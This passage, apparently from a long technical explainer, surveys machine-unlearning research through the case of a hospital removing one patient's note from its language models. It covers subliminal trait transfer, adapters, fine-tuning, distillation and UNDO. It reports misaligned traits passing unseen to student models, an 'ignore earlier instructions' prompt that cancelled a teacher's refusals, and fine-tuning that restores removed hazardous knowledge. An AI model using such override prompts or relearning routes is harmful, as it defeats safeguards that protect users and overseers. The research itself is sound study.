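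In the experiments, the gap for a single example correlated only weakly with the effect of training on it (0.05 to 0.27). After 200 steps on groups of examples with similar gaps, a group's average gap correlated much more strongly with the student's movement towards the trait (0.77 to 0.85). Liu and colleagues call this gradual movement "trait-direction drift". When they added a penalty to limit the drift, the owl rate for Qwen fell from 30.7% to 1.7%, and malicious answers fell from 29.5% to 6.4%.

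The penalty supports their account, but the developer has to know which trait to look for. It would be harder to use for one patient's note, because the hospital would first have to find a direction in the model that represents that note and little else.

### Whether filtering removes the influence

Filtering works best on material that a person or program can recognise. The hospital can prevent some disclosures by removing synthetic notes that contain the patient's name, phone number or a long copied passage. Evidence about the patient may still remain in how often ordinary words appear across the notes, even when no single note looks suspicious.

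The experiments on traits show that such evidence is difficult to filter. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish number sequences written by a teacher with a preference from ordinary ones, but its AUC was only 0.53. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) replaced a teacher's sequences with artificial ones that kept only part of the original information. In the cases reported, these still produced 40% to 92% of the original effect. Removing some of the sequences would do little if the rest had the same overall distribution.

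Rewriting the text to remove a teacher's traits has had mixed results. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* cites experiments in which shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the responses stopped the transmission. But in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) had a teacher with a favourite animal do the paraphrasing, and students' preference for that animal rose by up to 19 percentage points, even though the researchers had strictly filtered the paraphrases for faithfulness to the original. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found that neither filtering nor paraphrasing reliably removed a transmitted trait, even between different base models.

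A hospital that rewrites its synthetic notes to remove traces of a patient's record should at least avoid using the model that learned from that record, since it could add new traces. Using another model may weaken the traces, but the evidence doesn't support treating the result as equivalent to text from a model retrained without the record.

### An experiment on single records

Subliminal learning shows that traits can pass through unrelated text, but not that the influence of a single training record can. In most of the experiments, the trait came from an instruction that the teacher received every time it wrote, so the trait could affect every output, and the teacher's weights contained nothing to unlearn. One patient's note is one of hundreds of thousands of influences on a model, and it probably has no measurable effect on most of what the model writes.

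The theorem gives some reason to expect a very small effect. The loss in the theorem doesn't have to describe a trait, so it could also be the loss on the patient's note. If two teachers differ only in that the first took one small training step on the note, a student that imitates the first should assign the note a slightly higher probability than a student that imitates the second. This holds only for one step from a shared starting point, and the theorem gives no minimum size for the difference, so random variation in training could easily hide it.

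Meeus and colleagues and Mitchell and colleagues come closer to the patient's case, because they planted actual records. But their records appeared several times, and the models wrote text of the same kind as their training data, which could include fragments of the records. To test whether a single record can pass through unrelated text, researchers could adapt the planted-record design:

1. Write 6,000 fictional clinical notes with details that nobody could infer from the others. Divide them at random into two halves.
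2. Train two teachers from the same base model on the same large archive, adding one half of the notes to each teacher's data. Each note appears once.
3. Have both teachers write text on an unrelated subject from identical prompts, and remove anything that overlaps with the planted notes.
4. Fine-tune one student on each teacher's text, starting from the teachers' base model. Repeat with students from a different base model.
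5. For each note, compare its log-probability under the student whose teacher saw it with its log-probability under the other student.

If the synthetic text carries information about individual records, the notes should on average be more probable under the student whose teacher was trained on them. Both halves have the same style and subjects, so general knowledge of clinical notes would not create this difference. If the difference appeared only in students built on the same base model as the teachers, that would point to the same mechanism as subliminal learning.

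The experiment could detect a very faint influence. If the students differed on a single note as much as Banaei and colleagues' two training runs did on a single document (a standard deviation of 0.0075 nats per token), and the notes varied independently, the average over 6,000 notes would have a standard error of about 0.0001. The researchers could then detect an average influence of 0.0002 nats per token, about 1% of what one direct exposure added in Banaei and colleagues' experiment. But differences between two students may affect many notes at once, so the researchers would need to repeat the whole procedure several times. Even a clear average effect would not show how much any particular patient's note contributed.

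## Adapters and fine-tuned copies of a model

Departments in the hospital group could each adapt the first model to their own work, such as drafting discharge letters or coding diagnoses for billing. A department can train an adapter, which leaves the first model's weights unchanged, or fine-tune a full copy, which changes all of the copy's weights. The patient's note may have been in the first model's training data, in the department's own data, or in both.

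LoRA adds a correction $BA$ to each base weight matrix $W_0$ that it adapts, giving $W = W_0 + BA$. The right remedy depends on whether the note influenced $W_0$ or $BA$.

| Situation | Where the note's influence is | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Only the adapter trained on the note | $BA$ | Delete the adapter, or retrain it without the note |
| The base trained on the note | $W_0$, and possibly $BA$ | Correct the base, then train a new adapter on it |
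| The developer stored the unlearning in an adapter | $W_0$, with $BA$ counteracting it | Merge the adapter, then delete the old base and the adapter file |
| The developer fine-tuned a full copy of a base that trained on the note | The copy's own weights | Correct or retrain the copy |

### When only the adapter trained on the note

If the note was only in the adapter's training data, deleting $BA$ or retraining the adapter from $W_0$ on the remaining data removes the note's influence exactly. *AdapterSwap* (2024) divides the data among several adapters so that a deletion requires retraining only one. With Llama 2, deletion raised perplexity on the removed documents from 1.8 to 11.9.

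Deleting the adapter's file doesn't remove the note's influence if the department has merged $BA$ into the base. Merging is common because the merged model runs as fast as the original, as Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Low-Rank Adaptation for Foundation Models*. The department can undo the merge if it kept $BA$ or $W_0$. But if it has trained the merged model further, subtracting $BA$ doesn't reverse any effect the note had on the later updates. Deleting the adapter also doesn't change text the adapted model has written or students trained on its outputs.

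Deleting the adapter also removes what it learned from the department's other records. Yagnik, Gaur and colleagues (2026) measured this loss in *MAAT* and proposed a more selective method. They trained adapters on facts in question-and-answer form, then tried to remove half of the facts while keeping the rest. One of their baselines subtracts the whole adapter, which by their definition returns the model to its base. With this baseline, a Llama model with three billion weights failed to give 99.8% of the answers it was supposed to forget, but it gave only 0.4% of those it was supposed to keep.

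MAAT changes only $B$ and $A$, in three phases. The first is gradient ascent on the forget set with a safeguard. Let $g_f$ be the direction that raises the loss on the forget set, and $g_r$ the direction that moves the model away from its original predictions on the retain set. If the two overlap, the method removes the overlap:

$$g_f^{\perp} = g_f - \frac{g_f \cdot g_r}{\lVert g_r \rVert^2}\,g_r.$$

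With $g_f = (3, 4)$ and $g_r = (1, 0)$, the update becomes $(0, 4)$, which by this estimate leaves the retained predictions alone.

The second phase edits individual components of the adapter. A rank-8 adapter is a sum of eight components, each made from one column of $B$ and one row of $A$. The method scores each component by how strongly the loss on the forget set depends on it, sets the highest-scoring components to zero in some layers, and subtracts a multiple of the top-scoring half of $B$'s columns. The third phase repairs the damage by training on the retain set, with a term that keeps the model uncertain about the forgotten answers.

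In the table, "forgotten" is the share of forget-set answers that no longer contain the correct fact, and "kept" is the share of retain-set answers that still do. Another language model judged the answers in both sets.

| Method | Llama, forgotten | Llama, kept | Gemma, forgotten | Gemma, kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 57.4% | 53.2% | 61.2% | 51.0% |
| Gradient ascent with KL term | 33.8% | 69.8% | 42.8% | 61.6% |
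| Subtracting the adapter | 99.8% | 0.4% | 82.0% | 25.0% |
| Further training on the retain set | 77.4% | 35.2% | 51.4% | 70.4% |
| MAAT | 77.4% | 71.6% | 64.0% | 61.8% |

MAAT best balances forgetting and retention on both models, but its lead is very small on TOFU, where the Llama model forgot 67.5% and kept 46.6%, compared with 67.0% and 45.1% after further training on the retain set alone. The repair phase can also bring back what the first phases removed. In a smaller test without the subtraction step, a stronger repair raised the share kept from 83% to 90% but lowered the share forgotten from 48% to 43%.

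Yagnik and colleagues focused mainly on questions that ask why something happened, which earlier benchmarks almost never include. These questions matter for the patient because the answer to "Why does this patient take antiretroviral drugs?" is the diagnosis. MAAT removed 63% of such answers from the Llama model, and gradient ascent removed 44%. Neither figure compares the model with one trained without the facts. MAAT needs the retain set in two of its phases. A department that still has this data could instead retrain the adapter without the note, which would be exact unlearning.

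*TrustErase* (2026) suggests distilling an existing adapter into a new one that matches it on the retain set but not on the forget set. The paper does not test this idea, which would require the developer to specify, before training the new adapter, what might need deleting.

### An adapter trained on the old base

When the note was in the base model's data, correcting the base may not be enough. The department chose $B$ and $A$ to minimise the loss of the combined model on its own data $Q$:

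$$(B, A) = \arg\min_{B,\,A} L(W_0 + BA;\ Q).$$

The solution depends on $W_0$, so the adapter can carry information about the note even if $Q$ never mentioned the patient.

In the earlier example of a model that stores an average, the base stores 6, the mean of 2, 4 and 12. The department's data require an output of 10, so the adapter learns a correction of 4. After the owner of the 12 asks for its deletion, the group retrains the base, which now stores 3. The department attaches its old adapter and gets 7 instead of 10. Anyone who knows that the department was aiming for 10 can also subtract the 4 to recover the old base's 6, then use the new base's 3 to work out the deleted 12. An adapter trained on the corrected base would have learned 7 and revealed nothing about the 12.

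Real adapters probably reveal much less. They have far fewer parameters than the base, they fit their data only approximately, and compensating for one patient's note would do little to improve performance on a billing task. If the department's data are independent of whether the note was in the base's data, the data processing inequality also applies, so the adapter alone can't reveal more about the note than the old base did. But the size of the effect in a language model is an inference, because the studies that move adapters between bases measure only whether the adapted model still does its task well.

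The evidence is mixed on whether an adapter still works after its base model changes. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) warns that loading an adapter on any version of the base except the one it was trained on produces undefined behavior. *ReLoRA* (2026) tested old adapters on updated versions of an eight-billion-weight Llama 3.1 model and found that the result depended on how the base had changed. Removing one note would change the base very little, so the old adapter would probably keep working, and the department would have no practical reason to retrain it.

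Other researchers are trying to avoid retraining adapters even after large changes to the base model. *Adapt Once, Thrive with Updates* (2025) trains adapters to keep working when the developer updates the base. *Cross-LoRA* (2025) moves an adapter to a different language model without training data, by aligning the main directions of the two models' weights. Both methods reuse an adapter trained on the old base, including anything the adapter learned from that base.

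*Heirloom* (2026) uses a method that looks riskier for deletion. It is designed for phones, where a personal adapter for a 1.7-billion-weight model takes up 35 megabytes and becomes incompatible when the vendor replaces the base. The new adapter learns from the old base and old adapter together, so the phone doesn't need to keep the user's labelled data. If a hospital used this method after a deletion request, it would be distilling from an uncorrected teacher, and the note's influence in $W_0$ could reach the new adapter through that teacher's outputs.

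Researchers could test directly whether an adapter carries information from its base model's training data. They would train two base models on data that differs only in which planted notes it includes, train an adapter on each with the same department data and random seed, and move both adapters to a third base model trained without any of the notes. If the planted notes were then more probable with the adapter whose original base was trained on them, the adapter must have carried the difference.

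### Unlearning that can be switched off

An adapter can also contain the unlearning, as in BLADE, and switching the adapter off restores the model from before unlearning. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues welcome this partly because it makes debugging and later requests easier. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility*, present the same property as an advantage of their method, UUE. UUE inserts a matrix $U$ after the feed-forward part of selected layers, so that $Uh$ replaces the usual output $h$. The matrix starts as the identity, which changes nothing, and unlearning alters it mainly in directions that the retain set hardly uses. Removing $U$ restores the original computation.

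Developers routinely swap adapters on a shared base, so someone could restore the old model by accident. If the billing department replaces the unlearning adapter with its own, it runs $W_0$ plus a billing correction, and the patient's note is still fully present.

Merging the adapter into the base weights makes an accidental reversal less likely. The group computes $W_1 = W_0 + BA$, distributes only $W_1$ and deletes $W_0$. It also has to delete the adapter file, because anyone with both $W_1$ and $BA$ can subtract $BA$ from $W_1$ to recover $W_0$, apart from rounding. Even then, $W_1$ keeps whatever influence the unlearning method failed to remove.

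Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Recover-to-Forget*, use an adapter only to work out how to change the full weights. Computing a gradient for every weight in a large model takes a lot of memory, while an adapter's gradient is small. If $G$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to a full matrix $W$, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_B L = G A^{\top}, \qquad \nabla_A L = B^{\top} G.$$

In a new adapter $B$ is zero, so the second gradient is zero as well. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns and an adapter of rank 8, the first contains 32,768 numbers and $G$ contains 16.8 million. The adapter's gradient therefore reveals only a small part of $G$, and the method has to estimate the rest:

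1. Write several paraphrases of the question whose answer the model should forget, compute the adapter's gradient for each and average them.
2. On a smaller "proxy" model, compute both adapter gradients and full gradients for about 1,000 examples, and train a network (the decoder) to predict the full gradient from the adapter's.
3. Apply the decoder to the averaged gradient from the large model, and use the result to take one step on the large model's full weights.

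On MUSE, the method stopped a seven-billion-weight model from giving 84.1% of the target answers, compared with 79.6% when using the true gradient and 69.2% when changing only an adapter with the same kind of paraphrases. When the researchers fine-tuned each unlearned model on paraphrases of the removed facts, 22.5% of the facts came back with the method, 25.1% with the true gradient and 35.2% with the adapter. Each deletion took the method 2.9 seconds and 2.2 gigabytes of memory, compared with 5.8 seconds and 14.5 gigabytes for the true gradient.

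It is odd that the estimated gradient did better than the true one, but the true-gradient baseline used only one wording of each target, so the paraphrases may explain much of the advantage. Liu, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on how closely the proxy resembles the large model. Their error bound includes the difference between the two models' full gradients, which a developer can't check without computing the large model's gradient, the step the method is meant to avoid. A clinical note unlike any of the decoder's 1,000 examples would be a hard case for the method.

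### Full copies and the deletions that reach them

A fully fine-tuned copy stores the sum of the old base's weights and the change $\Delta$ from the department's training as one set of numbers, so it has no separate $W_0$ to replace.

After correcting the first model, the group could try subtracting the old base's weights from the corrected base's weights and adding the difference to the copy. This assumes that the correction doesn't interact with the department's training. The ReLoRA results give some reason to doubt this, since adapters moved to an updated base sometimes failed because of such interactions.

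If the note was in the department's fine-tuning data instead, the group can work on $\Delta$ alone. *Unmerge* (2026) estimates the part of $\Delta$ that came from the forget set and subtracts it. Training changes a layer's weights only in directions that the layer's inputs span, so the method builds the forget set's part from the inputs that the forget set produces at each layer. The target is a copy retrained from the same base on the remaining data, so the method can't remove anything the base had already learned.

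Correcting every copy takes a lot of work, so a developer may want to know which copies a deletion affects. Struckman (2025) studied this with image classifiers in *When Should Model Updates Propagate?*, a master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In her setting, a developer retrains a base model without some of its data after other developers have fine-tuned the old base to recognise dog breeds or aircraft manufacturers. She examined when the fine-tuned models need retraining too.

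How much a deletion changed a fine-tuned classifier depended strongly on how the deleted data related to the classifier's task. Pictures of dogs, for example, would probably matter more to the breed classifier than to the aircraft one. An earlier paper, *A Data Based Perspective on Transfer Learning* (Jain, 2023), supports the general idea. It estimated how including or excluding parts of the original data changes a fine-tuned classifier's predictions, and found parts of the ImageNet photograph collection whose removal improved performance on later tasks.

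None of the simple measures Struckman tried could reliably identify the affected classifiers by itself. The measures were accuracy and the related F1 score, the divergence between models' outputs, and the similarity of their embeddings (the internal representations of the images). Accuracy can miss a large change because two classifiers that are each right on 90% of images may get different images wrong, and so disagree on up to 20% of all images.

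Her own measure represents each model's embeddings as a mixture of bell-shaped clusters and compares the mixtures before and after the deletion. It predicted which deletions required retraining with high accuracy and recall, without needing a retrained copy of the fine-tuned classifier. A developer with hundreds of copies could use a similar measure to decide which to retrain first.

Struckman looks for deletions that meaningfully change performance on the later task, which is not what matters to the patient. Removing one note from hundreds of thousands would hardly change how well a billing model codes diagnoses, so a test of this kind would probably classify the copy as unaffected. The copy could still give the patient's diagnosis a higher probability than a model whose base was never trained on the note would.

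### A proof for topic models

In one simple setting, it is possible to remove a document's influence from a fine-tuned model without changing the base. Wei, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Unlearning in Topic Modeling and Downstream Tasks*, proved this for topic models, which ignore word order and treat each document as a mixture of topics. The base is a matrix $A$ with a row for each of $n$ words and a column for each of $r$ topics, and each column gives the probabilities of the words in that topic. (This $A$ is unrelated to the $A$ in LoRA.) To classify documents, a developer trains a short list of $r$ numbers, the head $w$, and scores a document with word counts $x$ by

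$$x^{\top} A w.$$

The score depends only on the product $Aw$, so changing the head $w$ can make up for an error in $A$. In an example with one word and one topic, the old base has $A = 2$, while a corrected base would have $A = 1.5$ and $w = 3.2$, for a product of 4.8. The developer can get the same product by keeping $A = 2$ and setting $w = 2.4$.

The full algorithm starts by subtracting the deleted documents from a stored table of how often words occur together. It then approximates the corrected topics $\bar A$ and head $\bar w$, using a Newton step for each, which is an update based on both the slope and the curvature of the loss. From these it computes the head that brings the old base closest to the corrected product,

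$$v = A^{+} \bar A\, \bar w,$$

where $A^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $A$. Finally, it adds random noise to $v$ to hide the remaining difference from retraining. The guarantee has the same $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ form as the definition of approximate unlearning given earlier.

The paper also shows how many documents a developer can delete before the model gets noticeably worse. With $m$ training documents, the number is at least proportional to

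$$\frac{m}{r^2\sqrt{rn}} \ \text{ for the base,} \qquad \frac{mq}{r\sqrt{rn}} \ \text{ for the classifier,}$$

where $q$ is the share of the rarest topic that the task depends on. Apart from constants, the classifier's limit is $qr$ times the base's. With 50 topics and a task whose rarest topic makes up 10% of the text, the developer can delete about five times as many documents from the classifier. The advantage disappears when the task depends on every topic, including the rarest.

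The result applies only if the developer releases $Aw$ as a single object and gives nobody access to $A$, which still contains the deleted documents' influence. If both $A$ and $w$ are available, the paper's guarantee requires correcting $A$ first. This is normally the case for a LoRA adapter, because the department stores it separately and runs it with a base model that other departments share.

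The proof is hard to extend to language models for deeper reasons. In a topic model, $A$ and $w$ are multiplied directly, but a language model has many nonlinear layers between its early weights and its output, so changing the last layer can't always compensate for changes to the earlier ones. The proof also requires that the head's training loss has a single minimum and that each topic has at least one word found in no other topic. Wei, Malladi and colleagues name the simplicity of topic models as their main limitation, and mention that these models don't generate text word by word. The classifier also returns only a label, while the hospital's model can write out the diagnosis.

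### Fine-tuning after unlearning

If the departments instead adapt the first model after the group has unlearned the note, their copies start from the corrected weights. But further training can undo the correction, even when the training data have nothing to do with the patient.

In *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used NPO and RMU to remove the weapons knowledge tested by WMDP from a seven-billion-parameter model, then fine-tuned it on school mathematics problems or news articles. Both methods worked well at first but lost their effect as the fine-tuning continued. RMU initially removed more of the knowledge, but its effect faded faster. Mathematics problems can't teach a model biology, so the knowledge must have remained in the weights. The paper also cites Łucki and colleagues, who restored most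 of the removed information by fine-tuning on 10 unrelated examples.

The effect is larger when the new data resemble what the model unlearned. The benchmark *BLUR* (2025) fine-tunes unlearned models on harmless text that overlaps with the forget set to varying degrees. All of this text reversed some of the unlearning, and text with more overlap reversed more. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) identifies syntax as an overlooked cause of these recoveries. Both findings are a problem for hospitals, because a department would usually fine-tune on other patients' notes, which share subjects and standard phrases with the deleted note.

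Fine-tuning can restore unlearned knowledge, perhaps partly because it reverses the unlearning step. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) tested this in small networks that store logical clauses. The researchers erased one clause, fine-tuned on unrelated ones, and measured how much of the change in the weights ran along the direction of the erasure. The share was close to 1 in every setting, so fine-tuning mostly moved the weights back along that direction. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) offers a compatible theory, in which unlearning makes the removed answers less likely but may leave the structure behind them in place. Training on related text can then strengthen that structure, even if the text contains none of the deleted examples. The theory covers only knowledge learned in fine-tuning, not in pre-training.

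Wang, Zhang and colleagues tried to make unlearning more durable by adding a penalty to its loss. They choose one ordinary fine-tuning dataset, multiply the model's output by a number $s$, and penalise the squared slope of the fine-tuning loss at $s = 1$:

$$L_{\text{unlearn}}(\theta) + \lambda\left(\frac{\partial L_{\text{tune}}(s\cdot f_\theta)}{\partial s}\bigg|_{s=1}\right)^{2}.$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the model's output. If the slope is zero, a small rescaling of the output wouldn't improve performance on the fine-tuning data, which is a rough sign that fine-tuning on such data will change the unlearned model less. The method was on average 23% more robust than RMU across six fine-tuning tasks, although its penalty used only one dataset.

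*Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports a stronger result on a set of factual questions. After 400 steps of its method, JensUn, and then fine-tuning on unrelated data, the model answered 3% of the forgotten questions correctly, compared with 23% for RMU, the best competing method. The researchers also retrained the model on up to 10 of the 20 forgotten questions about one topic, and it recovered at most one of the others. But JensUn resisted fine-tuning only after 400 steps. With the default of 200, a model would seem to have forgotten until someone fine-tuned it. The hospital group would therefore need to repeat its tests on each department's copy after fine-tuning, even if the first model had passed.

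## Unlearning before distillation

Fine-tuning can bring back unlearned material because the fine-tuned copy starts from weights that still contain it. A distilled student can start from fresh weights instead. If the hospital group unlearns the note before distilling such a student, the student learns only from the corrected model's outputs. It doesn't pick up material that remains in that model's weights but no longer affects its outputs. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) tested this order on whole abilities, such as predicting Korean text, and found that the abilities became much harder to restore.

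### Copying a model that never had the ability

Lee and colleagues started with a form of unlearning better than any developer could achieve in practice. They trained a model with 100 million weights on a billion tokens each of English and Korean, and another of the same design on only the English. They wanted to remove the Korean, so the English-only model was the retrained reference. They used it as a teacher and trained both the bilingual model and a student with random starting weights to match its probabilities on English and Korean text.

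The formerly bilingual model and the fresh student both reached a KL divergence close to zero from their English-only teacher. The researchers then fine-tuned all three models on about 8 million tokens of Korean, trying ten learning rates and recording the fastest recovery at each point. The formerly bilingual model relearned Korean quickly, while the fresh student learned it about as slowly as the English-only model. The researchers found the same pattern in arithmetic models with 300 million weights, where they aimed to remove multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

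A method that trains on outputs can at best match the retrained reference's outputs, and the ability still returned quickly after such a match. The match was close but not exact, so small differences in the probabilities may have contributed. But the fresh student also matched closely, so the old weights are the more likely explanation.

A toy model with two weights, $u$ and $v$, and output $uv$ shows how old weights can speed up relearning. The unwanted ability is an output of 1, and a model without it outputs 0. If the original model has $u = 2$ and $v = 0.5$, training it in very small steps to output 0 brings $v$ to 0 but leaves $u$ at about 1.94. A fresh student might have $u = 0.1$ and $v = 0$, which also gives 0. Now train both to output 1 again, with loss $\frac{1}{2}(1-uv)^2$ and a step of size $\eta$. The first step changes only $v$, and the new output is

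$$\eta u^2.$$

With $\eta = 0.1$, the old model's output rises to 0.375 and the fresh student's to 0.001. The two were indistinguishable beforehand because both output 0, which doesn't reveal the size of $u$.

### Unlearning first, then distilling

Developers don't normally have a retrained reference model to copy, so Lee and colleagues instead used models that had gone through ordinary unlearning with gradient difference, entropy maximisation or RMU. They distilled each unlearned model into a randomly initialised network of the same size, using the original training data and as many training steps as the original model had taken.

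Fine-tuning quickly undid unlearning that had looked very successful. Entropy maximisation, for example, had raised the loss on Korean from 3.5 to 12.4 nats per token, equivalent to guessing uniformly among about 240,000 tokens, while the loss on English rose only from 4.94 to 4.99. The distilled students relearned more slowly than the models they had copied, for all three methods and both tasks, and some relearned almost as slowly as models trained without the unwanted data.

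The weakest result was for RMU on arithmetic. Before unlearning, the model got about 87% of problems right, both in multiplication and division and in addition and subtraction. RMU reduced its accuracy to 6.8% on multiplication and division and 62% on addition and subtraction, while entropy maximisation reduced it to 1.3% and 80% respectively. The researchers suggest that distillation works less well when the teacher's unlearning was a poor compromise.

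They have since described a clearer failure. They made a small model trained on simple children's stories forget how to tell stories involving trees, then distilled it into another small model. Fine-tuning restored the ability in the student, which they say would not have happened if they had filtered the training data. The teacher no longer told such stories, but its probabilities apparently still contained enough information about them for the student to learn from.

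The student's starting weights matter as much as the order of the steps. Several newer methods use distillation but train the original model's weights. *Divergence Decoding* (2026) uses two auxiliary models to correct a model's predictions while it runs. To avoid running three models, it also trains the original model to imitate the corrected system on the forget set. *DUET* (2026) prompts a teacher to refuse, then trains a model to refuse without the prompt. Telling the prompted teacher to ignore earlier instructions raised its score on 500 Harry Potter questions from 4.5 to 37.6, close to the unprompted model's 40. The model trained with *DUET* held up better because it has no prompt to cancel. This is useful protection against users, but the matching experiment gives reason to doubt that it would survive fine-tuning. UNDIAL and SHRED also keep the original weights, so describing a method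 as distillation doesn't show that it removes suppressed material.

### Damaging the weights and repairing them

Training a student from random weights is expensive. Lee and colleagues therefore developed UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), which starts the student from a damaged copy of the unlearned model. If $\theta$ is the unlearned model's weights and $N$ is random noise of the kind used to initialise a new network, the student starts from

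$$\theta_{\text{start}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta + \alpha\beta N.$$

The developer then distils the undamaged unlearned model into this copy until the copy regains 95% of its teacher's performance on the material to keep, or has gone through the training data once. With $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.1$, a weight of 0.50 with a noise value of −0.20 becomes 0.188. Most of the damage at this setting comes from shrinking the weights. In the toy model, shrinking $u$ from 1.94 to 0.77 lowers the output after one relearning step from 0.375 to 0.06.

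A higher $\alpha$ gives more protection but takes more compute. Lee and colleagues measured protection on a scale from 0% for unlearning alone to 100% for retraining on perfectly filtered data. On Korean, protection rose roughly in line with compute, and even $\alpha = 0.2$ helped noticeably, but on arithmetic only an $\alpha$ of at least 0.55 made a meaningful difference. The noise scale $\beta$ mattered much less. At its strongest, UNDO matched retraining on filtered data with 60% to 80% of the compute. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

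They also tried UNDO on a real pre-trained model, Gemma 2 with two billion weights, to remove the hazardous knowledge that WMDP tests. UNDO slowed relearning again, but the model's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, was 4.88% lower on average. Once this loss is taken into account, UNDO was no clear improvement on the other robust methods in the comparison. The researchers had used a mild setting, $\alpha = 0.25$ with no noise, because the model didn't recover from stronger ones:

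| $\alpha$ | MMLU accuracy after repair |
|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 0.55 |
| 0.25 | 0.49 |
| 0.35 | 0.37 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 |

Guessing gives 0.25, so the strongest setting left no measurable ability. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the short repair, which used 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of Gemma 2's original training data. In the small experiments, repair at $\alpha = 0.6$ took about 35% of the original data for language and 20% for arithmetic. For Gemma 2, 35% would be 700 billion tokens. A large developer could afford that, but the experiment doesn't show that a repair of that length would work.

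### Cost, filtering and later results

Since Lee and colleagues announced the work in June 2025, other researchers have objected mainly to how much compute UNDO needs. Reaching 50% protection took about 30% of the compute for retraining, rather than the 1% one might have hoped for. The team was also surprised that distillation took so long. It suspects that keeping the temperature at 1 slowed distillation, and that the original models were trained so briefly that retraining needed little compute by comparison. A developer who was going to distil anyway, like the hospital whenever it replaces the clinics' model, needs extra compute only for the unlearning step.

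Lee has since become more pessimistic about unlearning in general. He argues that each of a network's weights supports many abilities, so removing one ability robustly means rebuilding much of the network, which takes a correspondingly large amount of compute. On this view, it may be misguided to look for a robust method that needs little compute. Removing an ability requires enough damage to the weights, but that damage doesn't guarantee that the ability is gone.

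Proud and Fram (2026) report results consistent with this in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, which covers models with up to eight billion weights. No method they tested both removed a skill or set of facts selectively and kept it from returning under attack. Some models that refused direct questions could still recognise the right answer when the question came in another form. A teacher like this could pass every test of its answers and still give a student information about the removed material through its output probabilities.

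Another objection is that the procedure may be a roundabout form of data filtering. A developer could label a few examples, train a classifier on them and skip whatever it flags. Distilling an unlearned model has much the same effect if the model produces noise on unwanted text and its other predictions are unchanged. The team replied that a filter removes texts but doesn't change the teacher's predictions on the texts that remain. Suppose a company has data centres in two cities, one of them secret. A filter would delete every sentence about the secret data centre, but a teacher that knows both locations may still give the secret city a high probability in a harmless sentence about the other. A developer can also test an unlearned teacher before distilling it, but can see the effect of a filter only after training.

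Both replies have some force, but filtering has since become more practical. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights and removed individual medical tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. Their classifiers took a small fraction of the compute for pre-training and worked even with imperfect labels, which weakens the argument that labelling a whole training corpus is impractical. For the largest model, filtering had the same effect on medical text as cutting the training compute by a factor of 7,000. It was also ten times as robust to fine-tuning as a leading unlearning method. However, filtering still requires training a new model.

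One critic suggested applying unlearning during pre-training, and Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, have now tested the idea. They filtered medical documents out of the training data, then took one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed documents after every 50 ordinary steps. They counted how many tokens of medical papers each model needed in fine-tuning to catch up with an unfiltered model:

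| Method, one billion weights | Tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.10 million |
| Filtering documents, then RMU | 0.15 million |
| Filtering tokens | 0.23 million |
| Filtering documents, with gradient ascent during training | 2.09 million |

The advantage over document filtering alone grew with model size, from 3 times as many tokens for the smallest model to 20 times as many for this one. General ability barely declined, but ability in biology, the closest subject, declined more.

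### Whether the order helps the patient

These studies remove broad subjects that made up a large part of the training data, while the patient wants to remove the influence of one note. Lee and colleagues draw this distinction and describe their work as removing abilities. Relearning speed is a reasonable measure for that purpose, since it shows how much work an attacker would need to do to restore the ability.

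Relearning speed is a poor measure of deletion. Glarou and Jaggi's model needed 20 times as much fine-tuning as a model trained without the filtered documents. That is excellent protection against misuse, but a model that had never seen the documents would learn them faster. For a single note, there is also very little difference in speed to measure, because any competent clinical model can learn one note in a few steps.

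The argument about order does carry over to records, under a strict condition. Let $Y$ be all the outputs that the unlearned teacher supplies for the student's training texts, and $Y_0$ the outputs that a retrained reference would supply. Suppose that for every set $A$ of possible outputs

$$\bigl|\Pr[Y \in A] - \Pr[Y_0 \in A]\bigr| \le \delta.$$

By the data processing inequality, the same bound holds for the student trained on $Y$ and the reference student trained on $Y_0$:

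$$\bigl|\Pr[\text{student} \in S] - \Pr[\text{reference student} \in S]\bigr| \le \delta$$

for every set $S$ of possible students. With $\delta = 0.01$, someone who received one of the two at random could say which it was at most 50.5% of the time. The teacher's weights don't appear in the condition, so they may still contain the note.

The student's texts and starting weights must not depend on the note. The student can start from random weights or from a public model that never trained on the hospital's data, which would save much of the compute. UNDO doesn't meet this condition because it starts the student from the teacher's weights. In the Gemma 2 experiment, it shrank those weights without adding noise. This made the model work badly but erased nothing, since anyone with the damaged copy could divide its weights by 0.75 and recover the unlearned model, apart from rounding. The repair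 changes the weights further, but nobody has measured how much of a single record would survive it.

Matching the outputs is the hard part. $Y$ includes probabilities at millions of positions, and a student given a fresh start can still learn any information they contain, as when Behrens and Zdeborová's student models recovered held-out answers. Unlearning can also overshoot. If the unlearned teacher gives "HIV" too low a probability after a certain list of drugs, a student trained on other notes with those drugs would copy the mistake, leaving a trace of the deletion.

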